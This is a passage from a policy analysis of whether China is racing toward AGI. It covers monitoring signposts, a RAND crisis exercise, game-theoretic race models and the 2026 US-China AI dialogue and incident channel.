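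In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that the China scholar Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. But it suggests that people close to the leadership are thinking about very powerful AI. A government with this fear might slow down, or it might decide that it should build such AI first.

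As of December 2026, this evidence best fits a China that is working at an ordinary pace with a growing interest in AGI. The Five-Year Plan makes it hard to believe that the Chinese state has no interest in AGI, but none of the evidence shows the sacrifices that would distinguish a race. This makes monitoring harder. Outsiders might notice if China had to build an AGI program from nothing, but it would only have to speed up work already underway.

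### Possible signposts

Stokes considers AI harder to monitor than nuclear programs in many ways. Chips, data centers, energy, software and skilled staff all have civilian uses, so finding them doesn't prove that a secret program exists. The table lists five possible signposts.

| Signpost | What it could show | How it could mislead | How China could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Capacity for more ambitious development | Companies also need chips to serve customers | Rent chips abroad, smuggle them or use Chinese ones |
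| Very large training runs | An attempt to pass the American frontier | Any competitive AI company needs them | Divide the work among several sites |
| Central funding | A decision by the state to give AGI priority | Officials may relabel ordinary projects to win grants | Pay through provinces, state banks or the military |
| Secrecy | Work that China thinks is too valuable to share | Companies also close their models to make money | Keep releasing older models |
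| Movement of researchers | Talent gathering around one project | A few famous names may hide the general trend | Leave people on their old employers' payrolls |

Chip purchases are the easiest of these to count, but the count is becoming less complete. Graylin told CFR that a Chinese food delivery company had appeared "with no notice" among the leading developers of open models, after training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 50,000 Huawei chips. A cluster like that would not appear in American export records, and a state program could surprise outsiders in the same way. An analyst who found the cluster before the model came out could also have raised a false alarm by mistaking it for a government project. Graylin says it probably began as a side project of the company's founder.

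Better methods also let developers do more with the same number of chips. In testimony to Congress, Chan describes how DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, have redesigned their models to need much less computing power and memory. An alarm triggered by a set number of chips would need a lower threshold as such methods spread, and ordinary companies would then set it off more often.

Watching for very large training runs has a similar problem. The most conspicuous are pre-training runs, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes an estimate that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing fell from 67 percent in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent by late 2026, while the share for post-training, in which developers refine the model through feedback and practice, rose from about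 5 to 55 percent. Developers can more easily spread some post-training across smaller sites. If Chinese laboratories follow the same path, a search for a single huge pre-training run could miss much of the important work.

China might also take a route that American analysts aren't watching. American Affairs describes a Chinese school of thought that expects AGI to come from embodied AI, meaning robots, self-driving cars and other systems that learn by acting in the physical world. The idea appears in the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes local AGI initiatives that expose AI to real-world problems, and ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports on plans for machines that would improve through such experience. To outside observers, much of this work would look like factory automation. Missing its significance would matter only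 if the approach worked, so analysts need to follow what Chinese systems can do as well as what goes into building them.

Central government funding comes closest to showing what the state wants. A budget line for AGI would be strong evidence that the state was pursuing it, especially if the government cut other programs to pay for it. But funding wouldn't reveal a race that a company started by itself. Graylin says the Chinese government didn't know or care about DeepSeek until the company released the models that made it famous. This suggests that Washington could detect impressive progress and wrongly conclude that Beijing had ordered it.

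Secrecy could be more informative in China than in the United States, because Chinese laboratories have been more open. Brookings notes that most leading Chinese models are free to download and that the laboratories publish technical reports on their innovations. If several of them stopped publishing in the same month, outsiders would notice. Similarly, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin, correctly, that this probably meant work on a bomb. A single company closing its models would be much weaker evidence. Graylin writes that Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba have already closed some or all of theirs, and that ByteDance did so to make money.

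It is easy to read too much into stories about researchers returning to China. Qian mentions two prominent returnees, the chief executive of Moonshot and Tencent's chief AI scientist, but also cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions six years later. It would be more telling if researchers from rival Chinese companies stopped publishing and attending conferences at about the same time.

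Qian also wouldn't treat China's electricity supply as a sign that it is about to catch up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Qian thinks Americans who are anxious about losing tend to mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. Analysts monitoring China would raise more false alarms if they made the same mistakes.

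Several signposts together can be much stronger evidence than one. Suppose each of two signs is four times as likely if China is racing as if it isn't. Starting from a 20 percent chance of a race, the first sign raises it to 50 percent and the second to 80 percent. The second sign adds that much only if the two are independent. A chip order, a new data center and a power line to the same site are closer to one piece of evidence than three. If Washington counted them separately, it could wrongly conclude that China is racing and start racing too.

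All this takes permanent staff and detailed knowledge of Chinese research. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, an older CSET study, warned that the United States and its allies still lacked the means to gather information detailed enough to support rational decisions. The study presented its work as a one-time demonstration that tracking was feasible, and its team was looking for an institution to sponsor a lasting effort.

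The United States would have a good chance of noticing an enormous new program, because construction, chips and staff are hard to hide all at once. It would be much less likely to notice if Beijing quietly told companies to put safety work aside and use their existing computers for AGI. That decision might leave few physical traces, and it would take effect sooner because the computers would already be running. *D* would therefore be long when *L* was short.

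### What officials might do with a warning

In Two Moonshots, one of RAND's crisis exercises, the warning comes at the start. Predd and colleagues summarize six runs of the exercise. Participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Staff members present courses of action, and the group recommends a response.

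The scenario has two turns. In the first, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for direct government support after crossing a performance threshold that it claims is AGI.

Participants often favored more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give AI laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or classified data. They also wanted the government to better understand frontier AI at home and abroad. Participants had to judge for themselves the technical claims behind the Chinese timetable and the American company's request.

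Participants' recommendations on speed depended on what they feared more. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or countering China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. Participants who believed in a lasting first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. The recommendations also depended on how much time participants thought they had.

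A clear warning therefore didn't settle what to do, even though everyone was looking at the same reports. Disagreement after a warning is a problem for monitoring because it adds to the response time. If China gained a decisive lead in 12 months and an American response took nine, Washington would have three months to be convinced and agree on a plan.

The exercise doesn't test whether the United States would detect a race, because the scenario supplies the intelligence. Girven, who writes about the exercises for RAND, describes the program as something China announces, which would make detection easier still. The program's size would probably also make this one of the easier races to notice, since $200 billion in a year is two and a half to four times what Graylin thinks China now spends on AI annually. Officials are more likely to face an ambiguous report about a smaller effort.

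The exercise also leaves out China's response to what the participants choose in the first turn; the second turn instead brings news from an American company. People may also take bigger or smaller risks in a two-hour game than they would in office. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. By the time he wrote, RAND had run its nine AGI scenarios 52 times. The exercise is fairly good evidence about which disagreements would surface in a crisis, but weak evidence about how often such a crisis would occur or how it would end.

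### When information makes a race more dangerous

In some formal models, ending uncertainty about rivals makes a race more dangerous, although Sarah Kreps's argument for speed treats that uncertainty as the main danger before AGI. A person deciding alone can't expect to lose by receiving free, accurate information, because she can ignore it, but two competitors can lose because each reacts to what the other knows.

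In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race among several teams to build AI. Each team has a random level of capability and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. The model compares teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The risk of disaster rises as the teams learn more about capabilities.

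For example, suppose there are two teams, each with a capability anywhere from 0 to 2. Each team cares only about winning safely, so a rival's success is worth no more to it than a disaster.

| What the teams know | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capability | 42% |

If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety, because the extra chance of winning isn't worth the extra risk of disaster. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, because the follower is willing to drop all precautions to overtake it. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe, but with a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

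The effect is sometimes weaker. If capability ranges only from 0 to 1, the three chances are 50, 67 and 67 percent, so learning about the rival does not raise the average danger.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, concludes more optimistically that a race is, on balance, less dangerous when capabilities are public than when each side knows only its own, unless small leads are highly decisive. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. The 2024 paper instead assumes that a small lead improves the odds of winning without guaranteeing it. Learning about a rival's capabilities then gives countries less reason to cut corners if they discover they are far apart, but more if they discover they are level.

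The effect of openness would therefore depend on how close the United States and China are and how much a lead of a few months matters. If the American lead is large, revealing it could reassure US policymakers. If the two countries are nearly level and AI is about to start improving itself, disclosing that could push both to take more risks.

Both models assume that every team is racing and is uncertain only about capability. Washington is also uncertain about China's aim, and good news about that aim could reduce the danger more than news about capability could. If the United States learned that China was moving at an ordinary pace, it would have less reason to cut corners, even if Chinese models were nearly as good as its own. Inspectors might be able to check whether anyone was using large computing clusters to train frontier models, and do so without revealing how capable the models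 were. Washington would then know more about *D* but still have to guess at *L*.

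## Does American racing change what China does?

American racing could cause a Chinese race, or prevent one. If inspectors established in March that China was moving at an ordinary pace, their finding could be wrong by June because the United States had started to race in April. Most of the calculations so far ignore this effect. They treat China's aim as a fixed fact that Washington doesn't know, like Saturday's weather for the host of the garden party, who can't cause rain by putting up a tent.

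The simplest rule of choice is to discard any policy that does worse than another in every future. Even this rule can fail if American racing changes what China does. In the worked model with an added danger of 10, racing gives the United States 60 against a racing China and 72 against an ordinary competitor, while Baseline gives 48 and 70, so the rule would discard Baseline. But if China would race only in response to an American race, racing gives 60 and Baseline gives 70, so Baseline is better.

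### The security dilemma

In 1950, the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps prompt its neighbors to arm. Everyone can end up with more weapons and no more security, even if nobody wants a conflict.

Robert Jervis later argued that the security dilemma is worst when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and attacking is easier than defending. AGI may meet both conditions. Chinese officials can't easily tell whether a new American data center is meant to serve customers, study safety or overtake China. And if governments expect the first country with AGI to win everything, they have a reason to treat any delay as dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller trace an all-out race to this expectation. China's leaders might race even if they didn't share it, because they thought the Americans did and would use AGI against them.

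China has another reason to respond in the RAND game, because each country does best by matching the other's choice when the added danger is 30.

### Could a large lead discourage China?

People who favor racing can answer that a rival with little hope of winning may not compete. In some economic models of patent races, a firm that falls behind stops spending on research because it expects to lose.

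The RAND game gives this result only if racing uses resources, such as money or engineers, that China wouldn't use otherwise. Suppose those resources are worth 5 to China, and coming first is worth 60 more than coming second. If racing raises China's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, the expected gain is 12, which is more than 5, so China races. If the American lead is so large that racing raises the chance by only 5 points, the expected gain is 3, and China doesn't race.

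But this works only if China can tolerate coming second. If it valued second place at −200, even 5 points would be worth 15 to it, and it would still race. So an American who believes losing would be a disaster, and assumes Beijing believes the same, should expect China to keep racing even with poor odds.

Discouraging the rival also depends on the size of the lead, and the United States would have to race for some time before its lead was large enough. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, according to *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. He was explaining why cooperation is difficult, but his view also suggests that the present lead is too small to discourage China. Sullivan and Feldman expect that even American superintelligence would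 make China start racing.

Both effects can appear in one rivalry. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906 and Germany responded by building similar ships. Britain then outbuilt Germany, which by about 1912 was shifting its attention back to its army. Britain kept its lead, but only after years of expensive construction and growing hostility, and the two countries were at war by 1914.

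### The two effects in numbers

The worked model's payoffs show how much these effects could matter. With an added danger of 30, the United States gets 28 from Baseline and 40 from Accelerated if its rival accelerates, but 70 and 52 if its rival is on Baseline. The chances below are invented.

| Effect of American racing | Chance China races if the US doesn't | Chance China races if the US does | Expected payoff of restraint | Expected payoff of racing |
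|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provokes China | 30% | 60% | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| None | 30% | 30% | 57.4 | 48.4 |
| None | 60% | 60% | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Discourages China | 60% | 30% | 44.8 | 48.4 |

In the first row, for example, restraint yields 0.3 × 28 + 0.7 × 70 = 57.4 and racing yields 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 52 = 44.8. Restraint would be better by 9 even if racing did not provoke China, and provocation widens the gap to 12.6. At 60 percent, the two policies tie if racing has no effect on China, so the whole advantage of racing in the last row comes from discouraging China.

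Let *p* be the chance that China races if the United States stays on Baseline, and *q* the chance that it races if the United States does. Racing then has the higher expected value when

42*p* − 12*q* > 18

If *p* is below about 43 percent, racing is the worse policy even if it is certain to stop China from racing. If *p* is above about 71 percent, racing is the better policy even if it is certain to provoke China into racing. The effect of American policy on China can therefore change the decision only when *p* is between those two figures. An official who is confident that China would race anyway, or that it wouldn't, can ignore that effect.

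In the formula, *q* has less weight than *p* because a racing United States has already created the danger. A Chinese race leaves a restrained United States 42 worse off, but a racing one only 12 worse off. The difference comes from the assumption that the second country to race adds no danger. If the danger is 30 when one country races and 45 when both do, racing yields 35.8 in the first row and 43.9 in the last, and restraint is better in both.

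### Treating China's response as the unknown

Washington can still compare policies by regret if it treats China's response to American policy as the unknown, rather than China's aim. China might race whatever the United States does, never race, race only if the United States does, or race only if the United States doesn't. American policy can't change which of these is true.

| How China behaves | Baseline | Accelerated | Monitoring |
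|---|---|---|---|
| Races whatever happens | 28 | 40 | 34.4 |
| Never races | 70 | 52 | 66.2 |
| Races only if the US races | 70 | 40 | 65 |
| Races only if the US doesn't | 28 | 52 | 34.4 |
| Largest regret | 24 | 30 | 17.6 |

The monitoring column uses the earlier figures of 70 percent detection, 10 percent false alarms and a cost of 2, and the assumption that a Chinese race, once underway, doesn't stop. Monitoring still has the smallest maximum regret, but it is now about three times as large. Monitoring does worst against a China that an early American race would have discouraged, because the Chinese race has already started by the time Washington sees the signs.

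If China currently has no interest in AGI but would respond to an American race, racing does much more harm. Baseline would give the United States 100, and racing would give it 40, because racing would turn China into a competitor.

The United States might discourage China from racing by threatening to race in response, without racing first. China would have less to gain by starting if Beijing believed that the United States would probably detect a Chinese race, and would race if it did but not otherwise. The same policy would reassure Beijing if it feared an unprovoked American race. Both effects depend on Beijing believing the promise to hold back as well as the threat, and the United States would break that promise if it raced because of a false alarm.

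### When the response is sabotage

China could also respond by attacking the American program instead of speeding up its own. In Root's first model, economic growth is highest if the United States and China cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

Some invented payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 12 and the other gets 2. Whatever its rival does, a country gains 2 by choosing sabotage, so both choose it and each gets 6 less than if both had cooperated.

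Root then adds three complications: repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each makes the competition more intense and less stable. If he is right about wonder weapons and preemption, American racing that brought a breakthrough closer would give China more reason to strike early, perhaps even if China had no wish to build AGI first.

In the last version of the model, risks such as misuse and loss of control accumulate, which could create the conditions for cooperation against the spread of AGI. In the invented example, suppose any sabotage adds a danger that lowers both countries' payoffs by 3. Sabotaging a cooperative rival then yields 9 instead of 12, which is less than the 10 from cooperating. Sabotage is still the best response to sabotage, so the danger would lead to cooperation only if the countries trusted each other. Root's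 models show which actions follow from assumed incentives, but not whether China's leaders have those incentives.

### How China has reacted so far

The best record of Chinese reactions is in chips, because American export controls have dates and Chinese orders and factories can be tracked. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chinese policymakers have an incentive to push harder for a fully self-reliant chip supply chain and to get more out of less computing power. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

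American controls probably strengthened China's push for self-reliance in chips, but they didn't start it. China set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips. Beijing also favored Chinese chipmakers after Washington relaxed the controls. If China favors its own chipmakers whether the United States tightens or relaxes controls, American policy can't fully explain that choice.

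Making chips at home also doesn't show that China is racing to AGI, because a government might want its own chips for phones, factories and missiles. But good chips could make it easier for China to start an AGI race later, so by encouraging domestic chipmaking, export controls might remove one obstacle to AGI without changing China's aim.

China's public reaction to the newest chip export rule was mild. On November 16 the Commerce Department required licenses for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies had been using them remotely. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, China's commerce ministry said the next day that it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. A day later Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport, the first time he had welcomed a foreign leader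 at an airport since taking power. The official Chinese account of their talks didn't mention chips. This shows that Beijing wanted a good summit, but it doesn't show what Beijing told its laboratories to do.

There is less evidence about American race rhetoric. After the Shenzhen summit Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent said of the race, "We must stay ahead" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). The USCC called for a Manhattan Project in November 2024, so if such talk strongly provoked China, signs of a Chinese race should have appeared some time ago. Seventeen months after that call, Kyle Chan told Congress in testimony published by Brookings that Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI as a general-purpose technology, not to reach AGI. This is weak evidence against a strong effect. Beijing may have discounted the call because no such project followed, and it might respond very differently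 to a real one. Official Chinese interest in AGI has also grown, and American talk could be one of the reasons.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

Nobody can observe how China would have behaved under a different American policy. The two governments also react to the same technical progress, which can make it look as though one is copying the other.

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all years bring an AI breakthrough. Each country has an 80 percent chance of speeding up in a breakthrough year and a 20 percent chance in any other year, and neither reacts to the other. China would then speed up in 68 percent of the years in which the United States did, but in only 32 percent of the rest. An analyst who didn't account for the breakthroughs would conclude that American racing more than doubled the chance of a Chinese race, although it had no effect.

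The order of events can also mislead, because a government may respond to a move it expects before its rival makes it. China also influences American policy. Head Topics notes reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits, and quotes him saying before his trip to China that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". If American controls are mildest when relations are good, China's friendliness after mild controls is weak evidence that the controls caused it.

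Public statements are also hard to interpret, because Chinese officials may blame American policy for decisions they had already made, or hide responses that it did cause. The evidence so far is consistent with China reacting to controls by seeking its own chips, but it isn't good enough to tell whether American racing would push *p* and *q* apart, or in which direction.

### The talks with China in 2026

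The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September, and the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* includes better communication about AI risks among the results.

Just before the September summit, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Chip export controls weren't on the agenda (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade mechanism during that round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

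The White House announced the results on September 25, and China confirmed them the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical, though the Americans call the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese call them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to create a channel for reporting incidents, but neither promised to slow down. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

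An incident channel needs rules about what to report. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chan expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Without the channel, the affected country might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

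On November 10 Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. After the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. No written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account partly supports Bessent's announcement, since it says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

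The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue was due on November 27. On November 24, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. As of early December, there doesn't appear to be a public account of the meeting or confirmation that it took place. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

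### Can talks change China's aim, or only reveal it?

A promise of restraint is weak evidence on its own, because China would have good reason to make one even if it were racing. Suppose the chance that China is racing is 20 percent, and that it would promise restraint 90 percent of the time if it were racing and always if it weren't. The promise lowers the estimate only to 18 percent. Suppose instead that the United States asks to inspect China's largest computing clusters, and that China would accept 10 percent of the time if it were racing and 60 percent if it weren't. Acceptance lowers the estimate from 20 percent to 4 percent. Refusal raises it to 36 percent, which is far from proof, since China may have other secrets in its data centers.

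Inspections could also change what China does, if China would race mainly out of fear. In the symmetrical RAND game with an added danger of 30, China should race if it thinks the chance of an American race is above 60 percent. If it puts that chance at 70 percent, racing is worth 43.6 to China and Baseline 40.6, so it races. If inspections of American laboratories lowered its estimate to 50 percent, racing would be worth 46 and Baseline 49, so China would hold back even though its leaders' goals had not changed.

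These would have to be inspections of the United States. Verifying what China is doing, which American officials naturally think of first, helps Washington decide whether to race but does nothing to calm Beijing. To change China's behavior, the United States would have to convince China that it wasn't racing, which is hard while its president says that the winner of the race wins everything.

If the added danger is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and reassurance doesn't work. Verification could then support restraint only by exposing cheating, so that each country would expect the other to respond if it cheated.

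NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, doubts that arms control suits AI. Treaties can cap missiles and inspectors can count them, but AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete through computing power, chip factories and talent. NIPP also thinks that China, which is behind in models and hardware, benefits if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. These are serious objections to a general cap on AI and to any slowdown that relies on China's word. They apply much less to an incident channel, which doesn't require either country to slow down or count anything.

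The channel could still help indirectly. McGuire thinks the dialogue could be a confidence-building measure, a small step that makes governments less suspicious of each other, but he told the same panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Officials who have spent a year exchanging incident reports might find it easier to discuss inspections. However, China could report its accidents honestly while racing in secret, so a working channel would not be good evidence about its aim.

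Excluding export controls from the September talks probably made agreement easier, but it left out what each side most wants from the other. The United States could offer China more chips in return for inspections of the clusters that use them. That would give China a reason to accept inspectors and to develop AI at an ordinary pace, but if China later expelled the inspectors, it would have more chips to race with.
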